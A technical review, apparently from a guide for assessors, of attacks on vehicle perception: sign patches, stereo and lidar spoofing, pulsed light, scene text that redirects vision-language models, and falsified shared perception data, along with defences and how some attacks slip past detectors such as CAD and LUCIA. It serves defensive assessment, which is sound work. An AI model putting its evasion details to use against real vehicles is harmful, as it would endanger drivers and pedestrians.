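Two months later, three of the four objectors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled a detector themselves. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they optimised a pattern over frames from videos filmed while approaching stop signs. In digital tests, the pattern fooled Faster R-CNN and transferred to YOLO. They printed three versions and drove past them. Two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third worked better but had a far more extreme pattern. Eykholt's group also extended its method to detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that YOLO missed the stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor video frames when a poster covered it, and in 63.5% when it carried stickers.

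Some perturbations survive a change of viewpoint, so the original objection was wrong as a general claim, though it was right that fooling a classifier on cropped images proves little about how a car would respond. The 2018 result doesn't settle this either, because the detector missed the sign in 72.5% of frames but still found it in the other 27.5%.

### Tests on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how far such attacks carry over to commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands in the US market. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which models they tested, but they list five candidates from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai.

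Wang and colleagues tested the three published sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world: the 2018 detector attack from Eykholt's group, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and FTE, published by Jia and colleagues in 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They optimised each attack on two open models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six variants for each type of sign and made every test on the cars a black-box transfer test.

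Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. The team tested six variants against each of these five functions, driving each of the 30 combinations three times.

| Car and function | Attack variants that hid the sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
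| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed against every car. The two variants that worked hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, and one of them was the attack from Eykholt's group, which had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%.

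The original papers mostly counted video frames in which a research model erred, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives in which the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The drop in the average from 51.6% to 6.67% comes partly from this stricter definition and partly from the attacks transferring poorly to commercial models.

Three runs per combination is also too few to rule out a successful attack. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The evidence for a low average success rate is much stronger, because 84 failures in 84 runs across 28 combinations are too many to be chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands,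 while the team tested only one model from each of four.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun, with the car moving at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. A slow approach gives the car many more chances to recognise the sign, so the tests may understate how well hiding attacks would work at normal speeds.

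### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures, which they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, in every run. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it, but these cars kept the sign and its location in memory until they had passed the spot.

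If a single detection is enough for the car to remember a sign, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the system needs 0.15 seconds to accept a sign. A three-second approach then contains 20 detection moments. If each moment is independent of the others, the probabilities are:

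hiding a sign, at 90% success per moment: 0.9²⁰ = 12%

making a false sign appear, at 10% success per moment: 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Judged by single moments, the hiding attack looks nine times better than the appearing attack. Over the whole approach it is seven times worse.

Independence is a strong assumption, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors come in runs. If an attack either succeeded at every moment of an approach or failed at every moment, hiding would work 90% of the time and the false sign would appear 10% of the time. Real results should lie between this case and full independence. With five independent moments instead of 20, the same rates would make hiding work 59% of the time and the false sign appear 41% of the time.

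The paper's own metrics follow the same reasoning but allow the success rate to vary with distance. Wang and colleagues divide the detection distance d into n equal stretches and measure the per-frame success rate f in each. At speed v, with a time t needed to memorise a sign, the approach contains d/(vt) moments, or k = d/(nvt) in each stretch. The estimated rates for the whole approach are:

hiding = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

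appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

For the attack from Eykholt's group, in a white-box test on a research model, the per-frame rate was nearly 100% beyond 20 metres but only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all six stretches was 56.8%. At 30 mph with t at one second, k is 0.37, and the formula gives about 15%. If the car needs only half a second to memorise the sign, the estimate falls to about 2%. Wang and colleagues averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second to produce these figures for hiding attacks:

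| Hiding attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

*Seeing isn't Believing* also describes an appearing attack. In the white-box test, its per-frame success rate was about a third of the hiding attack's, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding attack's. When the attack was transferred to other models, the estimate was 64.2%. Attackers may not need the more elaborate designs, since a pattern built to work at both long and short range improved average per-frame success by 22% but raised the whole-approach estimate only from 98.2% to 100%.

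A false stop sign could make a car brake unexpectedly, and a connected car might pass the false sign on to others. An assessor should therefore give false signs at least as much attention as hidden ones. However, Wang and colleagues did not place any false signs in front of the four cars, so they calculated the advantage of appearing attacks rather than measuring it on production vehicles. Such attacks can also work much better on some signs than on others. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines false signs drawn by image-generating models. Relying on what the generator had already learned, the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time for stop signs but only 14.6% for a Chinese speed limit sign.

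Spatial memorisation cannot fully explain why the attacks failed either. Car 1 resisted every attack without it, while Car 2, the only car the attacks fooled, had it. Wang and colleagues suggest that Car 2's maker may have tuned stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model, but they could not inspect the system to check.

### When the measurement itself is wrong

An altered sign is an attack on the model, because the camera records the sign accurately but the network misreads it. Other attacks exploit the physics of the sensor, so the data is already wrong when it reaches the network. A better-trained detector may resist a sticker on a sign, but it can't recover a pedestrian the sensor never recorded. The assessor has to ask whether an attack on the model transfers to other networks, and whether an attack on the sensor works on other sensor hardware.

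| Attack | Where the first error arises | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or false sign | In the network, from an accurate image | A model similar to the target |
| Repeating pattern seen by a stereo camera | In the matching of two accurate images | How stereo matching works |
| Pulsed light | In the camera, as it merges exposures | That the camera merges exposures taken in sequence |
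| Laser pulses sent to a lidar | In the sensor's distance readings | The lidar's scan pattern, often public |
| Misleading text | In how the network uses words it has read correctly | Little about the model |

#### Stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The horizontal shift between them, called the disparity, gives the distance:

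distance = focal length × separation of the lenses ÷ disparity

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 20 cm apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 14 pixels. If the software pairs the wrong points and gets 7 pixels, it places the object at 20 metres. A repeating pattern makes this mistake more likely because each part looks like several others.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can finely control the depth error with simple repeating patterns and no machine-learning optimisation. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The weakness affected two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking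 in a widely used driving framework. At 40 km/h, the highest speed they tested in simulation, a car travels less than six metres in that time.

Unlike the sign tests, this attack does not require a similar model to practise on, and it causes a braking command instead of a missing icon on a display. But not every repeating pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a plain repeated patch that barely affected the estimated depth, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute their attack to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so passing a test with an arbitrary striped board would not show that a camera is safe. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, attack stereo depth models with a texture that covers an entire object, because earlier attacks had mostly used flat patches against single cameras.

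#### Pulsed light

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them so that both bright and dark areas are visible. This relies on the light staying steady between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupt the process with a pulsing light that reaches some exposures more than others. The merged image can then be darker than it would be without the pulsing light. Compared with a steady light, the pulses made half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro at least 80% darker. Images from several other cameras mainly became brighter.

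Domeke and colleagues tested the attack in a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The region around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. Without the attack, OpenPilot displayed a green path on an empty road and a red path when an object blocked it. During the attack it displayed neither. They caution that this does not establish a failure of detection, planning or control.

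Several results suggest that pulsed light poses a limited threat to moving cars. The effect on the iPhone fell by about four-fifths between two metres and eight, and a car at 20 metres per second crosses those six metres in 0.3 seconds. Surrounding light also weakened the effect, cutting the typical shift from 60 brightness units in darkness to about 6 at 27 lux, the level of a dimly lit room. The light level was at least 25,000 lux on the sunlit roof where Wang and colleagues tested signs. Merging exposures explains only part of the effect, because a camera that doesn't merge them also lost at least half its image brightness in more than a quarter of frames. An assessor could reasonably treat pulsed light as a night-time, short-range risk for cars that rely mainly on cameras.

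#### Lidar spoofing

A lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, and the pulse goes out and back, so a false return that arrives ten nanoseconds early puts a point 1.5 metres too close.

Early attacks on lidar added objects that did not exist. In 2023, researchers from the University of Florida and other institutions removed real obstacles from lidar data for the first time by sending false reflections that made the sensor discount the real ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates both kinds of attack, cites work in which attackers injected thousands of points per frame, enough to form the shape of an object. The attackers needed publicly available information about the lidar's scan pattern but no access to the detection model.

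Lidar spoofing is limited by hardware and positioning rather than by access to the model. *MOBA* (2025) notes that it requires precise, synchronised hardware close to the target and in its line of sight, which is difficult to achieve against a passing car. Mirrors need no electronics or synchronisation, although they must still redirect the lidar beams as the car moves past. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors added false obstacles to lidar data and hid real ones in controlled experiments. These effects caused hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

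A car can also use lidar to locate itself, by matching each scan to earlier ones. Spoofing this function often failed in cities and indoors, where many real features help the car correct its position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, raised the success rate in such places by changing the false points over time. They also detected the attack by comparing lidar positions with readings from the car's inertial sensors, which measure its motion and do not respond to laser light.

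The effect of a successful attack on the car depends on its other sensors. *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks affect whole vehicles, describes a hidden object leading to a collision only where the car gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attacker keeps the object hidden almost continuously. A car that gives radar equal weight might still brake.

### Text that the model can read

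Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can explain a scene or propose a manoeuvre in words. These models can also read text in the scene, which gives an attacker another way to attack them. *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes text that acts as false evidence from text that acts as an instruction. A wrong label may lead the model to misidentify an object, while a written command may replace the task its operator gave it.

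Attacking the model with written text avoids much of the difficulty of a physical perturbation. Large, plain lettering remains readable over a wide range of distances and angles, which is why road signs use it. The attacker does not need to compute gradients, so keeping the model secret offers little protection. But people can read the text too, and may notice an odd message beside a road.

The measured effects of misleading text come from outside driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Digitally added text and real handwriting had similar effects. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an earlier attack, CHAI, in which text in the scene influenced what a robot did next. These results justify testing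 any driving system that uses a vision-language model, but they do not show how often an attack on a car would succeed. Misleading text would have much less effect on a system that used the model only to describe the scene and left braking decisions to separate software.

### Questions to ask of a reported success rate

- **What does the percentage count?** *Seeing isn't Believing* divides the number of fooled frames by all frames in a video. Other studies count photographs, target models or complete drives, and a figure in one of these units cannot be compared directly with a figure in another.
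- **When did the attack fail?** At 20 frames a second, a 90% rate over a three-second approach leaves six frames in which the detector works. Six consecutive frames last 0.3 seconds, which may be long enough for a car to memorise a sign. Six scattered frames may not be.
- **How often did the system succeed without the attack?** Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier had recognised the unaltered sign from the same position. Without such a check, an attack gets credit for signs that the detector would have missed anyway.
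- **Is it a white-box or a transfer rate?** For a transfer rate, the number and variety of target models matter more than the average.
- **Which parts of the car took part?** A test may stop at the camera or the detector and leave out tracking, memory and the other sensors. Each of these can suppress an error or make it last longer.
- **What were the speed, light, distance and number of runs?** Slow driving favours the car against hiding attacks, and darkness favours an attacker with a lamp.
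- **Would an ordinary disturbance have done the same?** Domeke and colleagues compared their pulses with steady light and with random flashing. Against random flashing, the share of iPhone frames that went almost dark was 25% instead of 50%.
- **What did the vehicle do?** A wrong label, a missing icon and an emergency stop can all appear in a paper as a successful attack.

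## Assessing attacks on perception data shared between vehicles

A roadside attacker has to get a false pattern through a car's sensors. An insider can bypass them by sending false data straight to the stage where the victim combines its own view with those of other vehicles. Zhang, Jin and colleagues write this combination as a function of everyone's data:

y = g(f(V), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ), f(A))

Here V is the victim's lidar scan for one frame, X₁ to Xₙ are the scans of n honest vehicles, and A is the attacker's scan. The function f stands for the processing that each vehicle does before sharing, g for everything the victim does after receiving the data, and y for the resulting list of objects. The attacker, who has valid credentials, adds a perturbation δ to one contribution and leaves the others alone:

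y′ = g(f(V), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ), f(A) + δ)

The attacker then searches for the δ that brings y′ closest to the desired false scene, within limits on what the shared data may look like. This is the same kind of optimisation as an attack on a single image, but here the attacker controls only one of the n + 2 inputs. The other inputs, including the victim's own scan, still describe the real scene and pull the result back towards it.

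### How the type of fusion changes the attack

The function f does almost nothing under early fusion, is the first part of the neural network under intermediate fusion, and includes detection under late fusion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected vehicles. The target was always within 30 metres of the victim.

| Fusion | Scenarios in which the attack invented an object | Scenarios in which the attack removed an object |
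|---|---|---|
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |

The study's headline success rate of over 86% refers to early and intermediate fusion. The criterion for adding a fake object was loose, since the attack counted as a success if a detected box overlapped the intended location at all. Removing a real object counted only if no detected box overlapped it.

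With late fusion, an attacker can invent an object just by adding a box to the list of detected objects it shares. Removing an object is nearly impossible if an honest vehicle also sees it, because that vehicle's box stays in the combined list. But the 0.3% figure makes late fusion look safer than it is. When several boxes overlap, the software usually keeps the one with the highest confidence score. An attacker can therefore send a slightly displaced box with a very high score, which will replace the correct one, an attack that Zhang, Zhang and Mao call trivial.

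An early-fusion attacker must produce a scan that a real lidar could have recorded, with one return per laser beam and no points behind solid surfaces. Deleting an object from the attacker's own scan worked only 5% of the time, since the honest vehicles' scans still contained it. The higher rate in the table came from adding false points in a shape optimised to cause detection errors. These attacks worked best when the attacker was close to the target and the honest vehicles were far from it.

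Feature maps have to obey far fewer physical rules, but the attacker must anticipate how the victim's network will combine them. Most recent designs use attention, a mechanism that gives each vehicle's data a weight at every location. The weights add up to one, so raising the attacker's weight lowers everyone else's. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, derive an upper limit on the attacker's weight α:

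α ≤ e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

N is the number of vehicles, and Δ is how far the perturbation raises the network's relevance score for the attacker's data. With five vehicles and no perturbation, the limit on the attacker's share is 20%, an equal share. A Δ of 3 raises the limit to 83%. With 50 vehicles, the same Δ gives only 29%, but a Δ of 5.5 gives 83% again, so adding honest vehicles weakens the attack only slowly. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 connected cars, an attack built on this principle made the victim miss between 71% and 100% of objects, depending on the fusion model, though one of the four models missed 40% without any attack.

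An attack that causes more errors is not always more dangerous. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced an older method designed to cause as many errors as possible, it added an average of 56 false objects to each frame but affected the chosen location in only 14% to 22% of scenarios. Many of the false objects were off the road or facing the wrong way, so software can easily recognise such a scene as false.

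### Preparing the data before the victim's frame exists

The formula uses the victim's current scan, but the insider has to work from the previous frame and shift the perturbation to the target's expected position. If the lidar completes a cycle in time T and each transmission takes time t, Zhang, Jin and colleagues calculate that the insider has T − 2t to compute the perturbation.

One attack on intermediate fusion took 89 milliseconds on average on an in-vehicle computer. With a 100-millisecond cycle, that leaves 11 milliseconds, or 5.5 for each of two transmissions. At 20 frames a second, the cycle is 50 milliseconds, so the attack would always be late.

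Old data had little effect on the attack's success, but limited computing time reduced it greatly. Restricting the attacker to one optimisation step per frame cut the success rate by 63 percentage points for inventing objects and 48 for removing them. Preparing a starting point in advance restored 53 and 8 of those points, respectively. With that starting point, preparing the attack a frame early made no significant difference.

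Later attackers do more of the computation in advance. Zhang, Zhang and Mao trained a small network to generate the perturbation, which cut generation time to 36 milliseconds, though on a server with a data-centre graphics processor. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), the attacker also trains offline, on a substitute for the victim's system, and during the attack needs only the data that vehicles broadcast.

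The attacker may not receive all of those broadcasts. A vehicle on the far side of the victim can be within the victim's radio range but outside the attacker's. When Wang, Muller and colleagues let the attacker receive only the victim's broadcasts, the established removal method hid a visible object in 1% to 15% of frames on three fusion models and in nearly all frames on a fourth. Their own attack, which targets the attention weights, succeeded in 78% to 99.6% of frames. Their tests also limited the attacker to smaller perturbations and at most two false objects per frame, so missing data does not explain the whole gap between the older method's results here and the 99.3% above. An assessor should check which vehicles' broadcasts the attacker could receive before accepting a high success rate.

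An attacker can also send data that takes the victim vehicle too long to process. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used such data to raise processing time to more than three seconds per frame on a real vehicle testbed, over 90 times the normal time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres in three seconds.

### Tests with three real vehicles

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also drove three cars with lidar, satellite positioning and V2X radios around Mcity, a mock town in Michigan for vehicle testing. They recorded eight scenarios and ran the attacks on the recordings, so no car acted on false data on the road.

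In one scenario, the victim car turns right at a green light while the attacker fabricates a car crossing its path. Under early fusion, the false car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped to give way. In another, the victim pulls out of a parking place as a vehicle approaches from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for 45 frames and failed for the last five, but by then it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. Although a brief view is enough for a road sign that the car remembers, it helps with a moving vehicle only if the car still has time to brake.

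### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

The same study proposes a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle maps the space around it as free, occupied or unknown and broadcasts the map, which is about 10 kilobytes. The receiver corrects the maps for movement since each was made and merges them, giving priority to its own. It then compares the merged map with the objects in the combined perception. An attacker may have added an object that appears in free space, or removed one from an occupied area where no object appears. If the conflicting area is larger than a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

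The attacker can also send a false map, but cannot change the maps from honest vehicles. CAD therefore works if at least one honest vehicle, which may be the victim, can see the affected area. In the simulated scenarios, maps from honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the space within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Coverage would be lower on a road with few connected cars. When the system used only the victim's map, its detection rate for invented objects fell from about 80% to about 71% under early and intermediate fusion. Its rate for missing objects fell from around 40% to between 24% and 29%.

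The CAD study's abstract reports a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false positives, but in the detailed results CAD detected 81% to 84% of the study's own attacks at the location under attack. Wang, Muller and colleagues argue that CAD finds only about 40% of removals and is close to random guessing. The 40% comes from a count over whole lidar images that also includes ordinary missed objects, many of them too far away for the maps to cover. That is a fair criticism of CAD as a general check on perception, but it understates how well CAD detects the removals it was built for.

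Zhang, Jin and colleagues calculate the false positive rate "on the whole LiDAR images", which leaves open whether they count frames or individual objects. If the rate is per frame and errors are independent, a system running at 10 frames a second produces

10 × 60 × 0.03 = 18 false alarms a minute

If the false-alarm rate is per object, ten objects in each frame would produce 180 false alarms a minute. A badly placed box tends to stay badly placed for several frames, so the alarms would come in fewer, longer bursts. More than 80% of the false alarms were for places over 60 metres from any honest vehicle. Ignoring those would leave fewer than four a minute if the rate is per frame.

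Even a few false alarms a minute would be too many if the car braked at each one. Suppose a car is attacked once, for five seconds, in 1,000 hours of driving. At the published rates, CAD would raise about 46 correct alarms and more than a million false ones. False alarms are more common for smaller objects, because an ordinary map error can cover much of a pedestrian. The false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars.

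### Consensus and trust scores

Other defences try to identify the vehicle that is sending false data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, propose ROBOSAC, which relies on the idea that honest collaboration should add to what a car sees without contradicting it. The car first detects objects from its own data. It then picks a random group of other vehicles, combines their data with its own and compares the two results. If they differ too much, it tries another group. If a share η of the other vehicles are attackers, the probability of finding at least one clean group of s vehicles in N attempts is

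p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

If 20% of vehicles are attackers, a random group of three contains no attackers 51% of the time, and seven attempts give a 99% chance of finding such a group. Groups of ten would need 41 attempts for the same chance. The formula treats each choice of vehicle as independent, which overestimates the chance of success when there are few vehicles. If one of five vehicles is an attacker, only four of the ten possible groups of three are attacker-free. Three attempts then succeed 78% of the time, close to the 77% Li and colleagues measured, while the formula gives 88%.

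ROBOSAC worked well against attacks that cause many errors. Li and colleagues scored detection by average precision, which penalises both missed and false objects. With five honest collaborators, the score was 81 out of 100. When one of the five was an attacker and the car had no defence, the score fell to 40, well below the 64 of a car that ignored all its collaborators. ROBOSAC raised it to 77. But each attempt took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, so the car could fit seven attempts between frames at five frames a second and only three at ten.

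Li and colleagues warned that a future attacker might change the output too little for ROBOSAC to detect. Hiding a single object does this, because the rest of the scene still matches the victim's own view. In tests by Wang, Muller and colleagues, ROBOSAC preserved a visible target in only 3% to 7% of frames on three of four fusion models. *CP-Guard* (2024) uses a similar sampling method without needing to know the proportion of attackers, but it also depends on the attack causing a noticeable disagreement.

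*Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023) introduces MADE, which runs two tests on each vehicle separately. The first measures how much the car's detections change when it adds that vehicle's data, and the second measures how unusual the resulting change in the features is. For each test, MADE calculates the share of clean examples that look at least as unusual. It rejects the vehicle if the shares are small enough, using cut-offs chosen to limit false positives. MADE assumes that the car's own data has not been tampered with. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops this assumption, since an attacker may have compromised the car's own feature map without being detected.

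LUCIA, from Wang, Muller and colleagues, changes the fusion step. It compresses the feature maps, measures how far each differs from the others, and reduces the attention weight of those that differ most. This takes about a millisecond, compared with 0.3 to 1 second for ROBOSAC on the same vehicle computer. LUCIA preserved 86% to 95% of targets in the victim's line of sight, but only 38% to 72% of those beyond it. Vehicles share perception data mainly to detect objects they cannot see themselves. If the attacker is the only other vehicle that can see such an object, no weighting method can recover it.

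Wang, Muller and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about LUCIA and could copy the victim's current feature map, which the timing constraint would normally prevent. LUCIA still preserved the target in 87% to 90% of frames on three models and in 56% on the fourth. Each test involved only one attacker.

*CP-Guard+* (2025) trains a detector on examples of attacks so that it can recognise malicious feature maps without repeated rounds of sampling. *GCP* (2025) argues that this requires knowing in advance how the attacker will alter the data. It also adds checks across frames, because most earlier defences examine each frame separately. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), the attacker uses past frames too, storing earlier feature maps from all the vehicles to choose when and where a false object will seem most believable.

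### Moving a real car by half a metre

A false object is harder to detect where few honest vehicles can see it, but such places are often far from the victim's path. In *Pretend Benign*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to avoid consensus defences. According to Zhang, Zhang and Mao, it puts its errors in blind spots, and in a typical example the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. Their own attack instead shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle that is close to the victim and in plain view, keeping it within half a metre of the true position in each frame.

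Such a shift creates little conflict for CAD to detect. A false car in an empty lane covers about 8 square metres of free space. If the attacker moves a real car 4 metres long sideways by half a metre, the box covers at most 2 square metres of new ground, below the threshold of about 2.7 that Zhang, Zhang and Mao use in their example. CAD also missed most shifts in their experiments, where the threshold was 1.7, because the displaced box stayed largely within the area that the maps marked as occupied. A much lower threshold would flag many ordinary errors. Zhang and Mao (2024), in *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, likewise say of an earlier version of the attack that a small conflict looks just like a benign mistake.

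ROBOSAC matches the displaced box with the original and treats them as the same object. LUCIA averages differences over the whole feature map. The attack changes at most a few hundred of the map's approximately 140,000 locations, so the attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

The danger comes from the sideways speed that the tracker infers, as with the van's drifting box. At 10 frames a second, three frames span 0.2 seconds, so a false position that shifts 0.5 metres over them implies a speed of 2.5 metres per second. A predictor that projects this speed two seconds ahead places the vehicle another 5 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane. Real trackers smooth out part of the jump. In the experiments, the shifts caused about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which typically led to a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres.

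Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested the attack on single frames. It succeeded in 75% to 94% of cases on three fusion models with simulated data. An attack counted as successful if the overlap between the detected box and the attacker's intended box was more than half their combined area. These tests used shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, so many were larger than those in the driving scenarios. A rival attack that brought the box no closer to its intended place on average still succeeded in 9% to 15% of cases, probably because the smallest shifts meet the criterion even without an attack.

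They then applied the attack to sequences of recorded traffic and counted how often the predicted path of the other vehicle came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated sequences, depending on the model and on what the attacker knew. In sequences recorded with real vehicles, it happened in only 7% to 11%. The vehicles in those recordings were farther apart to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

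In the closed-loop tests, the victim drove in a simulator and reacted to the false data. When the attacker made a car in the next lane seem to move into the victim's lane, the victim braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 cases (75%) and lost about half its speed within a second. When the attacker made a stopped vehicle seem to be out of the way, the collision risk rose in 4 of 10 cases (40%). In these cases, the victim braked with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision, compared with 2.6 seconds without the attack. Some runs ended in a crash. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 47% to 91% for unnecessary braking and from 17% to 69% for higher collision risk.

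### Checking one object at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence, PoseGuard, checks only objects that could affect the car's planned path. For each one, it compares the combined detection with the detection from the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it takes the area around that object from every vehicle's feature map and measures how much these areas differ. Limiting the comparison to a few hundred locations can reveal a change that would be too small to matter across all 140,000. The check takes less than 5 milliseconds.

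The table shows the share of attacks that each defence detected, with alarm thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. A detector that raised alarms randomly at that rate would detect 5% of attacks.

| Defence | Single frames, shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, simulated | Driving sequences, shifts up to 0.5 m, simulated | Driving sequences, shifts up to 0.5 m, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | about 6% |
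| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | about 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | about 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

PoseGuard is clearly the best of the four against this attack, but it missed about half the attacks on real recordings. It mainly detects the amplification that the attacker applies to the false features to outweigh the honest vehicles. Without amplification, the attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of single-frame tests, while PoseGuard's detection rate fell to between 9% and 15%. Zhang, Zhang and Mao present this as a trade-off between success and stealth, but an attacker who can try again in the next frame may accept a 50% success rate. An assessor should therefore treat the 58–84% as a result against one version of the attack, and ask how PoseGuard performs against an attacker who knows how it works.

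PoseGuard's 5% false positive rate causes the same difficulty as CAD's 3%. If it checked one nearby vehicle 10 times a second and its errors were independent, it would raise 30 false alarms a minute. Comparing the car's own detection with the combined one first would remove some of these, but this works only when the car can see the object itself.

### How far the results apply to real traffic

Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume a white-box attacker, but giving vehicles different perception models may not protect them much. The single-frame success rate was 87.5% when the attacker prepared the perturbation on one network and the victim used another, connected through an adapter, compared with 73.3% when both used the same network. The adapter passed on the false position as it would a true one. The test covered only one pair of networks, so other pairings may still offer some protection.

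The attacker did not need to know the victim's predictor either, because attacks prepared on one predictor worked at least as well on another. But both predictors received their input from a separate tracker. The study excludes systems that use one large network from sensors to planned path, which might smooth out the shifts or magnify them.

The closed-loop tests also favoured the attacker because the victim and the attacker were the only connected vehicles, so no other vehicle contributed honest data about the target. In single-frame tests, however, additional honest vehicles weakened the attack only slightly. The victim was travelling at about 22 km/h, and the results do not show what would happen at motorway speed, where unnecessary braking could cause a rear-end collision.

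Intermediate fusion is still largely a research design, and the experiments used academic models without any private checks a manufacturer might add. The simpler attacks on late fusion target a design closer to everyday use, since roadside units already send finished detections to passing cars.

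## Assessing attacks on vehicle messages and on the detectors that screen them

A basic safety message is easier for an insider to falsify than a shared feature map. The message holds only a few numbers about its sender, which the insider can replace directly, while an attack on feature maps needs a neural network to build it on. If two cars are travelling 40 metres apart at 20 metres per second and the one in front falsely reports a speed of zero, the car behind calculates that a collision is two seconds away.

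Other false values can also mislead a receiver. *VEHIGAN* (Shahriar, Ansari et al., 2024) describes a car that drives straight ahead but reports the heading and turning rate of a car changing lanes, which triggers a collision warning in the car beside it. Even true values mislead if they arrive late. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a position reported one second ago is wrong by 20 metres. Checking timestamps does not prevent this, because an insider can put old values into a new message, give it the current time and sign it.

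### Checking messages against physical rules

The simplest misbehaviour detectors apply fixed rules. One rule, the acceptance range threshold, rejects a message if the reported position is farther away than the radio could plausibly reach. Another, the simple speed check, compares the reported speed with the speed implied by successive positions. In *VeReMi*, Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) found that these two rules detect different attacks. If an attacker adds the same 300 metres to every position, the error cancels when the receiver subtracts one position from the next, so the speed check misses the attack, though the range check may catch it. If the attacker keeps reporting one fixed position nearby, along with the car's real speed, the messages pass the range check but fail the speed check.

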